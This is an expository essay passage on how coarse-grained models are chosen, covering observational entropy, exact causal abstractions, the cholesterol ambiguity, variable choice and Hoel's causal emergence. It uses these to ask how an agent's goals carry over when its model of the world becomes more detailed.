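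### Slow and conserved quantities

Robertson says that the autonomy criterion will not help physicists discover new coarse-grainings. In *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism*, te Vrugt (2021) thinks this is too pessimistic, because physicists can already find them by looking for variables that change slowly compared with the motion of the molecules. When variables change this slowly, the effects of the discarded details have time to fade.

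Conserved quantities are the usual candidates for defining macrostates. Energy cannot appear or vanish, so the energy in one part of a room can change only by flowing in or out, which takes a long time over large distances. A molecule's velocity, by contrast, changes several billion times a second through collisions. For a crystal, te Vrugt lists density, momentum and certain slow vibrations that exist because the atoms form a regular lattice. Goldstein and Lebowitz (2004), in *On the (Boltzmann) entropy of non-equilibrium systems*, add that Boltzmann's entropy agrees with the older thermodynamic entropy when the macrostate specifies the locally conserved quantities and each small region is in equilibrium.

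This is the best argument that nature favours some macrostates. Energy conservation doesn't depend on anyone's choice, and an observer who ignored it would miss a regularity that others could use.

But te Vrugt also describes coarse-grainings that physicists make for other reasons. In a turbulent fluid, small and large swirls affect each other, so the large swirls have no autonomous law. Engineers still simulate only the large ones and add an approximate correction for the rest, because their computers cannot simulate them all. With better computers they would include more detail. This coarse-graining is useful for designing aeroplanes and wind farms, although it fails Robertson's test.

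### How a system is coupled to its surroundings

Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, accepts that entropy depends on the choice of variables but denies that this choice depends on what anyone knows. Hot tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules. The relevant variables are the ones through which the system interacts with something else. If air in a box pushes on a single piston, the air's volume is the relevant variable. If it pushes on two pistons, one permeable to oxygen and one to nitrogen, the amounts of oxygen and nitrogen also matter. On this account, the Whifnium piston changes the entropy of mixing because it adds a new physical interaction, and the experimenter's knowledge matters only because it led to the piston.

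Rovelli then argues that different couplings can give opposite directions of time. For example, suppose a box is full of balls that move about and mix. If we paint yellow all the balls that start in the right half, their average position begins far to the right and drifts to the middle, so the entropy defined by that average rises. If we instead paint red all the balls that will end in the left half, their average position during the same motion begins near the middle and finishes far to the left, so the entropy defined by that average falls. For a small object that interacted only with the red balls, entropy would decrease towards what we call the future.

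The red balls also show how Rovelli's criterion differs from Robertson's. A law for their average position alone would wrongly predict that the average stays near the middle, as such averages nearly always do. So a physical coupling can pick out a variable that has no autonomous law in our direction of time, though it has one in the reverse direction.

David Albert objected that the real world has only a few fundamental interactions, so couplings cannot be as arbitrary as in the example. Rovelli replied that a single interaction can connect systems in countless ways. For example, human eyes respond to light through three kinds of colour receptor, but an unlimited number of other responses to the same waves are possible.

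An agent with fixed sensors and actuators could use Rovelli's criterion, because its body determines its couplings. But if the agent gets a new instrument, the relevant variables change, and it does not follow that what the agent cares about should change too.

### Observational entropy

A more recent definition makes the choice of cells an explicit part of the formula. For a coarse-graining C that divides the microstates into cells, Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2020), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, define

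S_C = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Vᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the system is in cell i and Vᵢ is the number of microstates in that cell. (The formula leaves out the constant k.) It is the sum of two kinds of uncertainty: −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ measures the uncertainty about which cell the system is in, and Σ pᵢ ln Vᵢ is the average Boltzmann entropy within the cells.

For example, suppose we know that a = 1 in the three-switch system and consider the four remaining states equally likely. If the cells are a = 1 and a = 0, the system is certainly in the a = 1 cell, which contains four states, so the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the cells are b = 1 and b = 0, each has probability ½ and contains four states, so the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08. Both calculations use the same probabilities for the eight states.

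An agent can't find a useful coarse-graining just by minimizing entropy. *Basics of observational entropy* (2020) reports that refining a coarse-graining never raises the entropy, so the finest partition, which simplifies nothing, always reaches the minimum. *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020) repeats Jaynes's advice that physicists must choose the right variables before observational entropy will match thermodynamic entropy.

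Researchers now choose different coarse-grainings for different processes. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses one that tracks a small system together with the energy of its surroundings, one that tracks how energy spreads through space, and one that tracks only the total energy, for isolated systems that are driven from outside or suddenly disturbed. *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (2025) examines how known constraints and prior information should enter the definition of observational entropy. This matters because the basic formula spreads each macrostate's probability evenly over its microstates, even when the observer has reason to weight them differently.

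Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2025), in *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics*, study instruments that measure energy with limited precision. The measured entropy and work depend on that precision, and a process can look reversible to one observer and irreversible to another. But the laws that relate these quantities, including a version of the second law, have the same form at every precision. Observers therefore cannot use the form of the laws to decide which of their coarse-grainings is right.

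Even a fixed precision does not determine the cells. Small differences add up, as they do in approximate lumping. An instrument may be unable to tell the first energy level from the second, or the second from the third, and still tell the first from the third, so "indistinguishable" levels do not form separate groups. Rubino and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the energy scale into equal intervals that start at the lowest level, and they note that another starting point would work too. Moving the starting point can put two neighbouring levels into different cells without any change to the instrument.

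### Several autonomous descriptions of one gas

If autonomy picked out a single set of macrostates, a gas would have only one autonomous description. Physicists use at least three.

| Description | What it records | Where it has laws of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Temperature, pressure and volume of the whole gas | At or near equilibrium |
| Hydrodynamic | Density, velocity and energy at each point | Over distances much longer than a molecule travels between collisions |
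| Kinetic | How many molecules have each position and velocity | In a dilute gas, down to the distance between collisions |

Shalizi and Moore say that the thermodynamic and hydrodynamic descriptions coexist because people use them to answer different questions, "not because one is more objective than the other". Finding the pressure on the walls does not require knowing the velocity of the air at each point, but predicting a draught does.

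The best partition also depends on the time between observations. Shalizi and Moore consider measuring the pressure and energy of a litre of gas at fixed temperature once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that one year's values don't help predict the next year's. The best predictive partition then has one cell, although the same variables are useful over shorter times.

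They also propose a score, predictive efficiency, which is the share of the information in the present state that helps predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them help predict the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. The microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits and has an efficiency of 0.5 over a nanosecond. The score is higher for the coarse description, but it does not identify a unique one, because in a perfectly isolated gas every conserved quantity has an efficiency of 1, and so does any coarser version of it, such as whether the energy is above or below some threshold.

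These three descriptions are nested, because the kinetic one determines the hydrodynamic one, which determines the thermodynamic one. But descriptions based on different conserved quantities can conflict more seriously. In a sealed and insulated box of argon, neither the total energy nor the number of A1 atoms ever changes. An old model with one two-valued variable that never changes would fit "high energy or low energy" and "mostly A1 or mostly A2" equally well, just as the old lamp fits switches a and b. If the old model included a thermometer, we could tell which fit was right.

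### "The room is at 20°C"

An agent with a goal about temperature can keep that goal after Whifnium is discovered. The new variables divide each old macrostate into smaller ones, according to how much A1 and A2 the gas contains, but these all have the same temperature as the macrostate they came from. The agent can read off the temperature and apply its utility as before.

A goal about entropy is harder to carry over to the new variables, because entropy depends on the size of the cells. Suppose an agent's goal is to avoid raising the entropy of its gas supplies, and it has a mole of A1 next to a mole of A2. Removing the partition between them leaves the entropy unchanged in the old variables but raises it by 11.5 J/K in the new ones. Both sets of variables still give correct predictions within their range, so to choose between them the agent has to know why anyone wanted low entropy. If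 the purpose was to preserve the ability to do work, and the agent can get the pistons, it should use the new variables.

Temperature goals have a different weakness, which is that they can become ambiguous in a more detailed model. The old thermodynamic model assigns a room a single temperature, but a more detailed model allows the temperature to vary from place to place. Suppose half of the room is at 15°C and the other half, with the same volume and pressure, is at 25°C. The average over the volume is 20°C. If someone sealed and insulated the room and let the air settle, it would reach about 19.9°C, because the cool half contains slightly more air. A thermostat in the warm half would read 25°C. We can't choose between these three ways of assigning a temperature based on experience with uniform rooms, because they all agree there.

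Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to carry over when the model changes, but their reason applied to a gas at equilibrium, and the air in this room is not at equilibrium. To work out how much heat the air holds, we should use the temperature it would settle at, but to keep a person in the cool half comfortable, we should use the 15°C there.

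## When does a coarse causal model agree with a detailed one?

An agent that wants a room to be warmer has to predict what will happen if it turns on a heater, and it may not be able to learn this by watching the room. In the three-switch example, for instance, switch c's long-run record looks exactly like the old lamp's, but turning c on by hand has no lasting effect because c goes back to copying a at the next step. Causal models describe what happens when someone changes a variable, so a coarse-graining that has to agree with them must meet a stricter condition than one that only has to predict an undisturbed system.

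### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some background variables. For example, a model could have the equations A = U and C = A, where the background variable U is 1 with probability ½ and otherwise 0. If nobody intervenes, A and C are always equal, so we can infer from C = 1 that A = 1.

An intervention sets a variable to a value and overrides its equation. The intervention do(C = 1) replaces C = A with C = 1 but doesn't change the equation for A, so A is still 1 with probability ½. The intervention do(A = 1) makes C equal 1 as well. A model with the equations C = U and A = C would produce the same observations, but setting C would change A, and setting A would not change C.

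A causal model gives a probability distribution for each intervention, including the empty intervention, which changes nothing. The modeller decides which interventions to allow. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, describe a room with two light bulbs and a switch that nobody can reach. People can remove a bulb but can't turn one on, so the model allows only interventions that set a bulb to 0.

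### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues also define what it means for a coarse causal model to agree with a fine one. Their definition uses two maps. The state map τ sends each fine state to a coarse state, so it is a coarse-graining map like φ. The intervention map ω sends each allowed fine intervention to a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine model if, for every allowed fine intervention i,

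τ(P_fine under i) = P_coarse under ω(i).

On the left, we intervene in the fine model and coarse-grain the resulting distribution. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. The two routes must give the same probabilities.

The definition puts two conditions on ω. First, every allowed coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that it represents something that could happen. Second, ω must preserve order. If fine intervention A includes every setting made by fine intervention B, then ω(A) must include every setting made by ω(B).

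An example from the paper shows why the condition on order is needed. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the coarse variable Y is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y equal 1. If we then also set X₁ to 0, Y becomes 0. In the fine model the second intervention only adds to the first, but the corresponding coarse interventions, do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0), contradict each other. The probabilities agree at each stage, yet the coarse model wrongly implies that we must undo the first intervention before making the second.

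For the three switches, suppose the old model also lets someone turn the lamp ON, after which it stays ON for the next step with probability 0.9. Setting either a or b to 1 has the same result, but setting c to 1 does not, so the interventions rule out c but leave a and b tied.

### Averaging the variables of a linear model

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can form an exact coarse model. Their fine model has n causes W and m effects Z, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. The theorem requires one unit of any cause to add the same total amount, a, to the effects. The average effect then equals an/m times the average cause, plus averaged noise. (The paper prints the coefficient as a/m, and Beckers and Halpern, whose work comes up below, give the correct version.)

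For example, take two causes and two effects, without noise:

Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ and Z₂ = 4W₁ + 2W₂.

One unit of W₁ adds 1 + 4 = 5 to the effects, and one unit of W₂ adds 3 + 2 = 5. The coefficient is 5 × 2/2, or 5.

| W₁ and W₂ | Average cause | Z₁ and Z₂ | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 14 and 16 | 15 |
| 0 and 6 | 3 | 18 and 12 | 15 |
| 6 and 0 | 3 | 6 and 24 | 15 |

Someone who knows only that the average cause is 3 can correctly predict an average effect of 15. The average cause would not be enough if W₂ had no influence on Z₂, because causes of 0 and 6 would then give an average effect of 9, while causes of 6 and 0 would still give 15.

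The theorem also requires interventions to set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. If someone sets only W₁ while W₂ keeps varying, the average cause has no fixed value, so no coarse intervention corresponds to the detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues note that all their examples of exact transformations depend on similar limits on interventions.

### Stricter definitions

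Exactness can also hold between unrelated models. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with two such models, each of which allows only the empty intervention and gives one outcome a probability of 1. If τ maps every state of the first model to the certain outcome of the second, the second is an exact transformation of the first. The first is also an exact transformation of the second, under a map built the same way in the other direction.

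Beckers and Halpern first require the two models to agree for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background variables. This requirement still allows some odd cases. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ in one model, while the two variables are independent in the other. The only allowed interventions in the first model set X₁, and those in the second set both variables to the same value. After any of these interventions, both variables have the chosen value, so the models agree even though only one contains a causal link.

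The problem is that the modeller chose ω separately from τ. In this example, τ leaves every state unchanged, but ω turns an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ, matching a fine intervention to a coarse one only if τ maps the states compatible with the fine intervention onto exactly those compatible with the coarse one. In the example, setting X₁ alone must then translate to setting X₁ alone, so the two models no longer agree.

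Each definition in their sequence keeps the earlier requirements and adds another.

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Intervening and coarse-graining give the same result in either order |
| Uniform transformation | This holds for every distribution over the fine background variables |
| τ-abstraction | τ determines ω, and every coarse state has a fine state |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Every possible intervention on the coarse variables has a fine counterpart |
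| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable is a function of its own block of fine variables |

An election is a simple example of such blocks. The fine model has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way. The coarse model records only the number of votes in each group, so each coarse variable has a block of 33 voters. Changing one person's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model.

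Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice, but the definition excludes some familiar coarse models. For example, an object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on mass, so the detailed variables cannot be divided into a separate block for each energy. For such cases, they keep the weaker τ-abstraction, with interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

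None of these definitions helps the agent choose a block for the lamp, because switch a can serve as the block, with b and c left over, and so can switch b.

### Choosing the variables and the interventions

The linear example also has several exact coarse models. Suppose that an agent's old model contains only the equation Y = 5X, and that every variable in both models is 0 unless someone sets it. The averages and two other choices of τ fit this equation equally well.

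| What Y means | What X means | Effect on Y of one more unit of W₁ | Effect on Y of one more unit of W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Z₁ and Z₂ | Average of W₁ and W₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Z₁ | (W₁ + 3W₂)/5 | 1 | 3 |
| Z₂ | (4W₁ + 2W₂)/5 | 4 | 2 |

All three are exact transformations under the theorem's interventions. If the agent wants to maximize Y and can add one unit to either cause, it is indifferent under the first map, prefers W₂ under the second and prefers W₁ under the third. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

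The choice of allowed interventions also matters, because each one adds a condition that τ must meet. If only the empty intervention is allowed, c could pass as the lamp in the long run, but it fails once the agent can set it.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that causal models make no testable predictions until we determine which actions in the world count as which interventions. Determining this could help the agent choose between a and b. If it used to turn the lamp on with a button, and the fine model shows that the button sets a but not b, then a is the better candidate. This doesn't break the tie if the button sets both switches, and the agent may also care about a lamp that it has never been able to control.

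### Total cholesterol

Different ways of carrying out the same coarse intervention may also have different effects. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and experiments with diets that changed it gave conflicting results. The total includes LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through the problem with invented figures.

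| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Raising total cholesterol from low to medium reduces the risk to 0.1 if the increase is in HDL and doubles it to 0.8 if the increase is in LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium could involve either increase, so Spirtes and Scheines call this manipulation ambiguous.

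A randomised trial of a single diet would not reveal the ambiguity. It would yield a single risk, without showing that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol could have had the opposite effect on heart disease. Observational data can mislead in a similar way. In the invented population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL. About 61 percent of those with medium total cholesterol therefore have heart disease, but a drug that raised only HDL would produce a risk of 10 percent. Spirtes and Scheines recommend reporting the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the different mixtures, or admitting that the answer is unknown.

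Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most definitions of causal abstraction assume that fine interventions with the same coarse translation have the same effects, so these definitions fail when the effects differ. They propose a more general definition without this assumption and a test for whether limited fine-level data are enough to answer a given coarse question.

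Spirtes and Scheines also consider a second set of figures, in which the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whatever the mixture of HDL and LDL. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so setting the total to medium still has no definite effect on that disease. The same coarse variable can therefore be good enough for predicting one effect but not another. Dong's definition in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* reflects this, since it allows an intervention to be well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined too.

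An agent whose goal is medium total cholesterol could still apply that goal in the fine model, since LDL and HDL levels determine the total. The ambiguity affects the reasons for having the goal. If someone chose it to prevent heart disease, the agent should treat the two mixtures very differently, but the transferred utility is the same for both.

### Merging states that have the same effect

The cholesterol case suggests a way to construct coarse variables instead of guessing them, which is to merge fine states only when they have the same effect. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed this idea for images that influence a person's, an animal's or a machine's behaviour. Two images i and j belong to the same cell if

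P(T | do(i)) = P(T | do(j)),

where T is the behaviour and do(i) means showing image i. The resulting partition is unique, because having equal effects is an equivalence relation: if i has the same effect as j, and j the same as k, then i has the same effect as k. No other partition can be coarser and still keep every difference in effect.

The four cholesterol states show how the answer depends on the chosen effect. (Spirtes and Scheines's example also includes a Disease 2, which LDL causes.)

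| Chosen effect | Resulting cells |
|---|---|
| Heart disease, first set of figures | Four, one for each state |
| Heart disease, second set of figures | Three, by total cholesterol |
| Disease 1 | Two, by HDL |
| Disease 2 | Two, by LDL |

Applying the definition directly would require an experiment on every fine state. Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem reduces the number needed. A learner first groups the fine states, which are images in their work, that predict the same behaviour in data collected without intervening. Under the theorem's assumptions, the causal partition almost always keeps these groups whole and merges some of them, so a few experiments are enough to find out which to merge.

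The learner can also construct the coarse effect instead of being given one. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the same researchers construct the cells of the cause and of the effect together. They later applied the approach to Pacific wind speeds and sea surface temperatures, and it recovered El Niño.

This is the strongest case so far for a unique coarse-graining, because the partition follows from the causal facts once someone has chosen the fine variables for cause and effect. The causal facts also help to name the cells. If the old model specified that the lamp wakes a sleeper with probability 0.7 when ON and 0.1 when OFF, the agent could look for the cells with those probabilities. But it would first have to find the sleeper in the new model, which is another translation problem.

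Equal effects may not be a good enough reason to merge two states. Kinney and Watson, in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that causal feature learning merges some states that an agent has practical reasons to separate, and separates others that it has practical reasons to merge. For example, a doctor who treats only patients with a risk above 0.5 has no use for the difference between 0.3 and 0.4. Kinney and Watson propose a version that takes the agent's interests into account. Using it requires knowing what each outcome is worth, so it doesn't work for an agent in an ontological crisis.

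Treatments with equal outcome probabilities can still affect individuals differently. For example, two drugs may each cure half of all patients, but not the same half. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes a stricter condition for merging treatments, which requires each individual to have the same outcome under either one.

### Green, grue and the choice of fine variables

All these methods start from a given set of fine variables. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, questions whether there is a right set. The example has two particles with positions P₁ and P₂ on a line, which stay where they are unless someone moves them. We can describe the same system with

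C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

C and D together determine both positions, so no information is lost. They also obey the same kind of law, since each keeps its value unless someone changes it.

An intervention that changes only one variable in one description can change both variables in the other. Suppose P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing only C, to 4, while D stays at 8 moves the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

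Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. In outline, if a list of variables x changes according to x(t) = Bx(t − 1) + e, where B is a matrix of causal strengths and e is background noise, then for any invertible matrix M the variables y = Mx obey

y(t) = (MBM⁻¹)y(t − 1) + Me.

This is another linear model of the same system. The title refers to "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, and "grue" seems artificial only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Similarly, C and D look like mixtures only if we start with P₁ and P₂, which are equally mixtures of C and D. Eberhardt examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can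 help us choose between such sets of variables. Experiments alone cannot settle the choice, because we have to choose the variables before we can say that an experiment changed only one of them.

Spirtes considers the objection that each particle has its own location, while C depends on two places. To change C without changing D, someone would have to adjust both particles together, and no signal could coordinate this instantly between them. Spirtes grants that this may make the positions the right variables here, but doubts that this argument helps in most sciences. Inflation and gross domestic product, for example, do not occupy separate regions of space. A drug might also change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL, and for that drug, the total and the difference would be the variables that can change one at a time.

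Requiring separate blocks does not avoid the problem, because an abstraction can be constructive in one description of a system but not in an equivalent one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows this with two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each of which represents one concept. We can replace X₁ with a variable Y₁ that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and rename X₂ to Y₂. The first concept now depends on both variables, and setting X₁ to 0 means copying the value of Y₂ into Y₁ instead of setting a variable to a constant. The fine and coarse models still agree exactly if we translate the interventions too, but the abstraction is no longer constructive.

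Zaghw and colleagues also prove that every constructive abstraction on a given set of blocks still holds if we relabel the values within each block, or move its variables to new positions and keep track of them. Any other invertible change of description breaks at least one such abstraction, though others may still hold.

In *The problem of variable choice*, Woodward (2016) assumes that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis. This seems right for planning, because an agent's motors can change only some variables separately, though its goals may be about others.

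### What can experiments identify?

In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) study how much of a hidden causal model a learner can recover from pairs of observations made before and after an unknown random intervention. Earlier research showed that a learner can identify the full model from such pairs if every hidden variable can be changed on its own. Li and colleagues allow interventions that change several variables at once and calculate how detailed a model the learner can then identify. For instance, if every available diet changed LDL and HDL together, a learner might have to treat them as a single variable.

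Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, study systems in which many fine variables influence each other only through a few hidden factors, which form the coarse model. Without further assumptions the factors are not unique, because one could split a factor in two without affecting anything observable. To prevent this, they assume that each factor has at least one fine variable that influences only that factor and at least one that only that factor influences (its "anchors"). The network of causal links among the fine variables then determines the factors uniquely, except for their order.

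The values of the factors are still not unique. We can relabel them in any reversible way and adjust the equations to match, and no observation of the fine variables or intervention on them will reveal the change. Saulus and colleagues show that if each factor is a linear function of the fine variables that influence it, we can change only its scale and zero point, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can also multiply by a negative number, which reverses the order of the factor's values. In simulations where a perfect correlation of 1 was theoretically possible, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, ignoring sign.

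The lamp had the same ambiguity, since ON could mean either a = 1 or a = 0. An agent that wants more of some factor may therefore identify the factor correctly but not know whether to raise or lower it.

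## Can a measure of causal strength pick out one right scale?

Several coarse causal models can agree exactly with the same fine one, so an agent that has checked them all for errors still needs a way to rank them. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed ranking descriptions of a system by causal strength. A coarse description can have stronger causal relationships than the fine one it comes from, which they called causal emergence. If one coarse-graining always came out strongest, an agent could choose it without considering anyone's interests.

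### Effective information

Their measure, effective information (EI), works like a randomised experiment. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and lets it take one step. EI is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter set and the state that followed, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other on average. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the formula

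EI = (1/n) Σₛ D(Pₛ ‖ E).

Here Pₛ is the distribution of next states after state s, E is the average of these distributions over all n states, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. Each term measures how much the distribution of next states differs when the system starts in s rather than in a random state.

Hoel gives simple cases in *a primer on causal emergence*. If a bulb is always on when its switch is up and always off when the switch is down, EI is 1 bit. If the bulb fails to light 20 percent of the time when the switch is up, EI falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 settings, each with its own brightness, has an EI of 8 bits.

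Two things can lower EI. The next state may be partly random, or many states may lead to the same next state, so that the result says little about where the system began. Hoel measures the first with determinism and the second with degeneracy. If H is the entropy of a distribution in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, then

determinism = 1 − (average of H(Pₛ) over all s) / log₂ n,

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n,

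EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

The difference in the last line is the system's effectiveness. A coarse model has fewer states, so log₂ n is smaller, but its EI can still be higher if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls.

### Seven noisy states and one that stays put

Hoel's main example is a Markov chain with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. If it starts in the eighth state, it stays there.

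The average distribution E gives every state a probability of 1/8, so degeneracy is zero. For each of the seven noisy states, the divergence from E is log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and for the eighth state it is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. EI is therefore (7 × 0.19 + 3)/8, or about 0.54 bits. (Hoel prints 0.55.)

To score a grouping, Hoel assumes that setting a coarse state means setting each of its fine states equally often. Grouping the seven noisy states gives a chain with two states, each of which always leads back to itself. Its determinism is 1, its degeneracy is 0 and its EI is 1 bit. Grouping only some of the noisy states gives an EI between that of the ungrouped chain and 1 bit.

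| Cells into which the seven noisy states fall | EI of the whole chain, in bits |
|---|---|
| Seven (the fine model) | 0.544 |
| Three | 0.811 |
| Two | 0.918 |
| One | 1 |

Hoel searched every possible grouping and found none with an EI above 1 bit. An exhaustive search is possible for eight states but not for large systems. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a machine-learning method, NIS+, that learns a system's dynamics from data and looks for a coarse-graining with high EI.

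A coarse model cannot contain information that the fine model lacks, so the gain needs explaining. Hoel compares it to error correction. Suppose a communication channel accepts four symbols, scrambles the first three among themselves and delivers the fourth intact. A sender who gives each symbol its own meaning sends 2 bits per use, but only 0.81 bits get through. A sender who treats the first three symbols as a single "0" and the fourth as "1" sends only 1 bit per use, but all of it gets through. With the first code, a message of twelve binary digits takes six uses of the channel and probably arrives garbled, while the second code takes twelve uses and delivers it without errors.

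Claude Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the most information it can carry under any choice of input probabilities. Grouping states changes those probabilities. In the eight-state chain, a uniform choice between the two coarse states selects the eighth fine state half the time, instead of one time in eight. Hoel argues that some systems use their full "causal capacity" only when someone intervenes on them at a coarse scale.

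### Scoring the three switches

The three-switch example gives the measure a harder job, because two of its coarse-grainings match the old lamp exactly.

| Description | Number of states | EI, in bits | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three switches | 8 | 1.531 | 0.510 |
| a and b | 4 | 1.062 | 0.531 |
| a | 2 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| b | 2 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Whether a differs from b | 2 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
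| Whether a differs from c | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For a switch that keeps its value with probability 0.9, EI is 1 bit minus the 0.469-bit entropy of a 90–10 split, so a and b each have an EI of 0.531 bits. The full model has a higher EI because c records the old value of a perfectly, so the next state gives a full bit of information about a, along with 0.531 bits about b.

EI separates some of these candidates. The variable that records whether a differs from c scores zero, because its next value does not depend on its present one. But the two maps the agent has to choose between are identical as two-state chains, so they get the same score, and no refinement of the arithmetic would change that.

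Searching over all partitions doesn't help either, because it returns the fine model. Whatever the input probabilities, the next state carries at most 1.531 bits about the present one, so no grouping can score higher. An agent that only maximised EI would therefore not coarse-grain at all. It would first have to settle on two states, which it can do from its old model, but that leaves the tie unresolved.

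### Which interventions count equally?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that causal emergence comes from a mismatch between two probability distributions. His version of the eight-state chain sends each of the first seven states to state 1 and again leaves the eighth where it is. This chain has no noise, but its high degeneracy gives it the same EI as Hoel's, 0.54 bits. Grouping the seven states again raises EI to 1 bit.

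The fine calculation gives each of the eight states equal probability, so the group of seven has probability 7/8. The coarse calculation gives that group probability 1/2. Aaronson says that a fair comparison should derive the coarse distribution from the fine one. Both models then score 0.54 bits. They would also tie, at 1 bit, if we used the coarse distribution for both and divided the group's half equally among its seven members. With matching distributions, a coarse model can never score higher than the fine one, because the fine state determines the coarse state.

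Hoel replies in the *primer* that matching distributions would make coarse causal relationships depend on irrelevant details. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that realize each. Researchers don't run experiments this way. They try both switch positions about equally often, and in medical trials they assign patients to treatments without counting the molecular states that make up each treatment.

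This argument defends the uniform distribution well if we have already chosen "up" and "down" as the things to vary. It gives less support for comparing scores across groupings, because each grouping then gets a different experiment. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved EI to be the unique or best measure of causation. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports the related criticism that no empirical evidence favours a uniform distribution over others.

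In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) responded by testing whether the effect depends on EI. They collected about a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and applied them to a chain whose states form two groups. The system alternates between the groups, so the coarse model is perfectly predictable however noisy the fine one is. They weighted the interventions in three ways: equally, by each state's long-run frequency, and equally among states close to the actual one. Every measure showed causal emergence under some conditions. The only combination that never showed it was EI for the whole system with long-run weights, the case Aaronson's argument covers.

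Applying one of these measures to Hoel's eight-state chain shows why the result is so general. The philosopher Ellery Eells measured causal strength as the probability of the effect given the cause, minus its probability without the cause. The move from one noisy state to another has probability 1/7, so it can score at most 1/7, whatever weights we use. After grouping, the move from the group of seven back to itself scores 1, also with any weights.

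So Aaronson's objection does not defeat every version of causal emergence. But Comolatti and Hoel compared a fine model with one obvious grouping. Their results show that a coarse description can be stronger by many measures. They do not show that those measures rank the same partition highest among thousands, which is what an agent looking for a unique map needs.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) accepts the calculations but argues that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns our knowledge of the system. Anyone who intervenes on a coarse state also intervenes on the fine states that make it up, so the coarse description adds no causal power of its own. It does help people predict and control the system. Dewhurst allows that higher-level causation may be no more than this kind of emergence.

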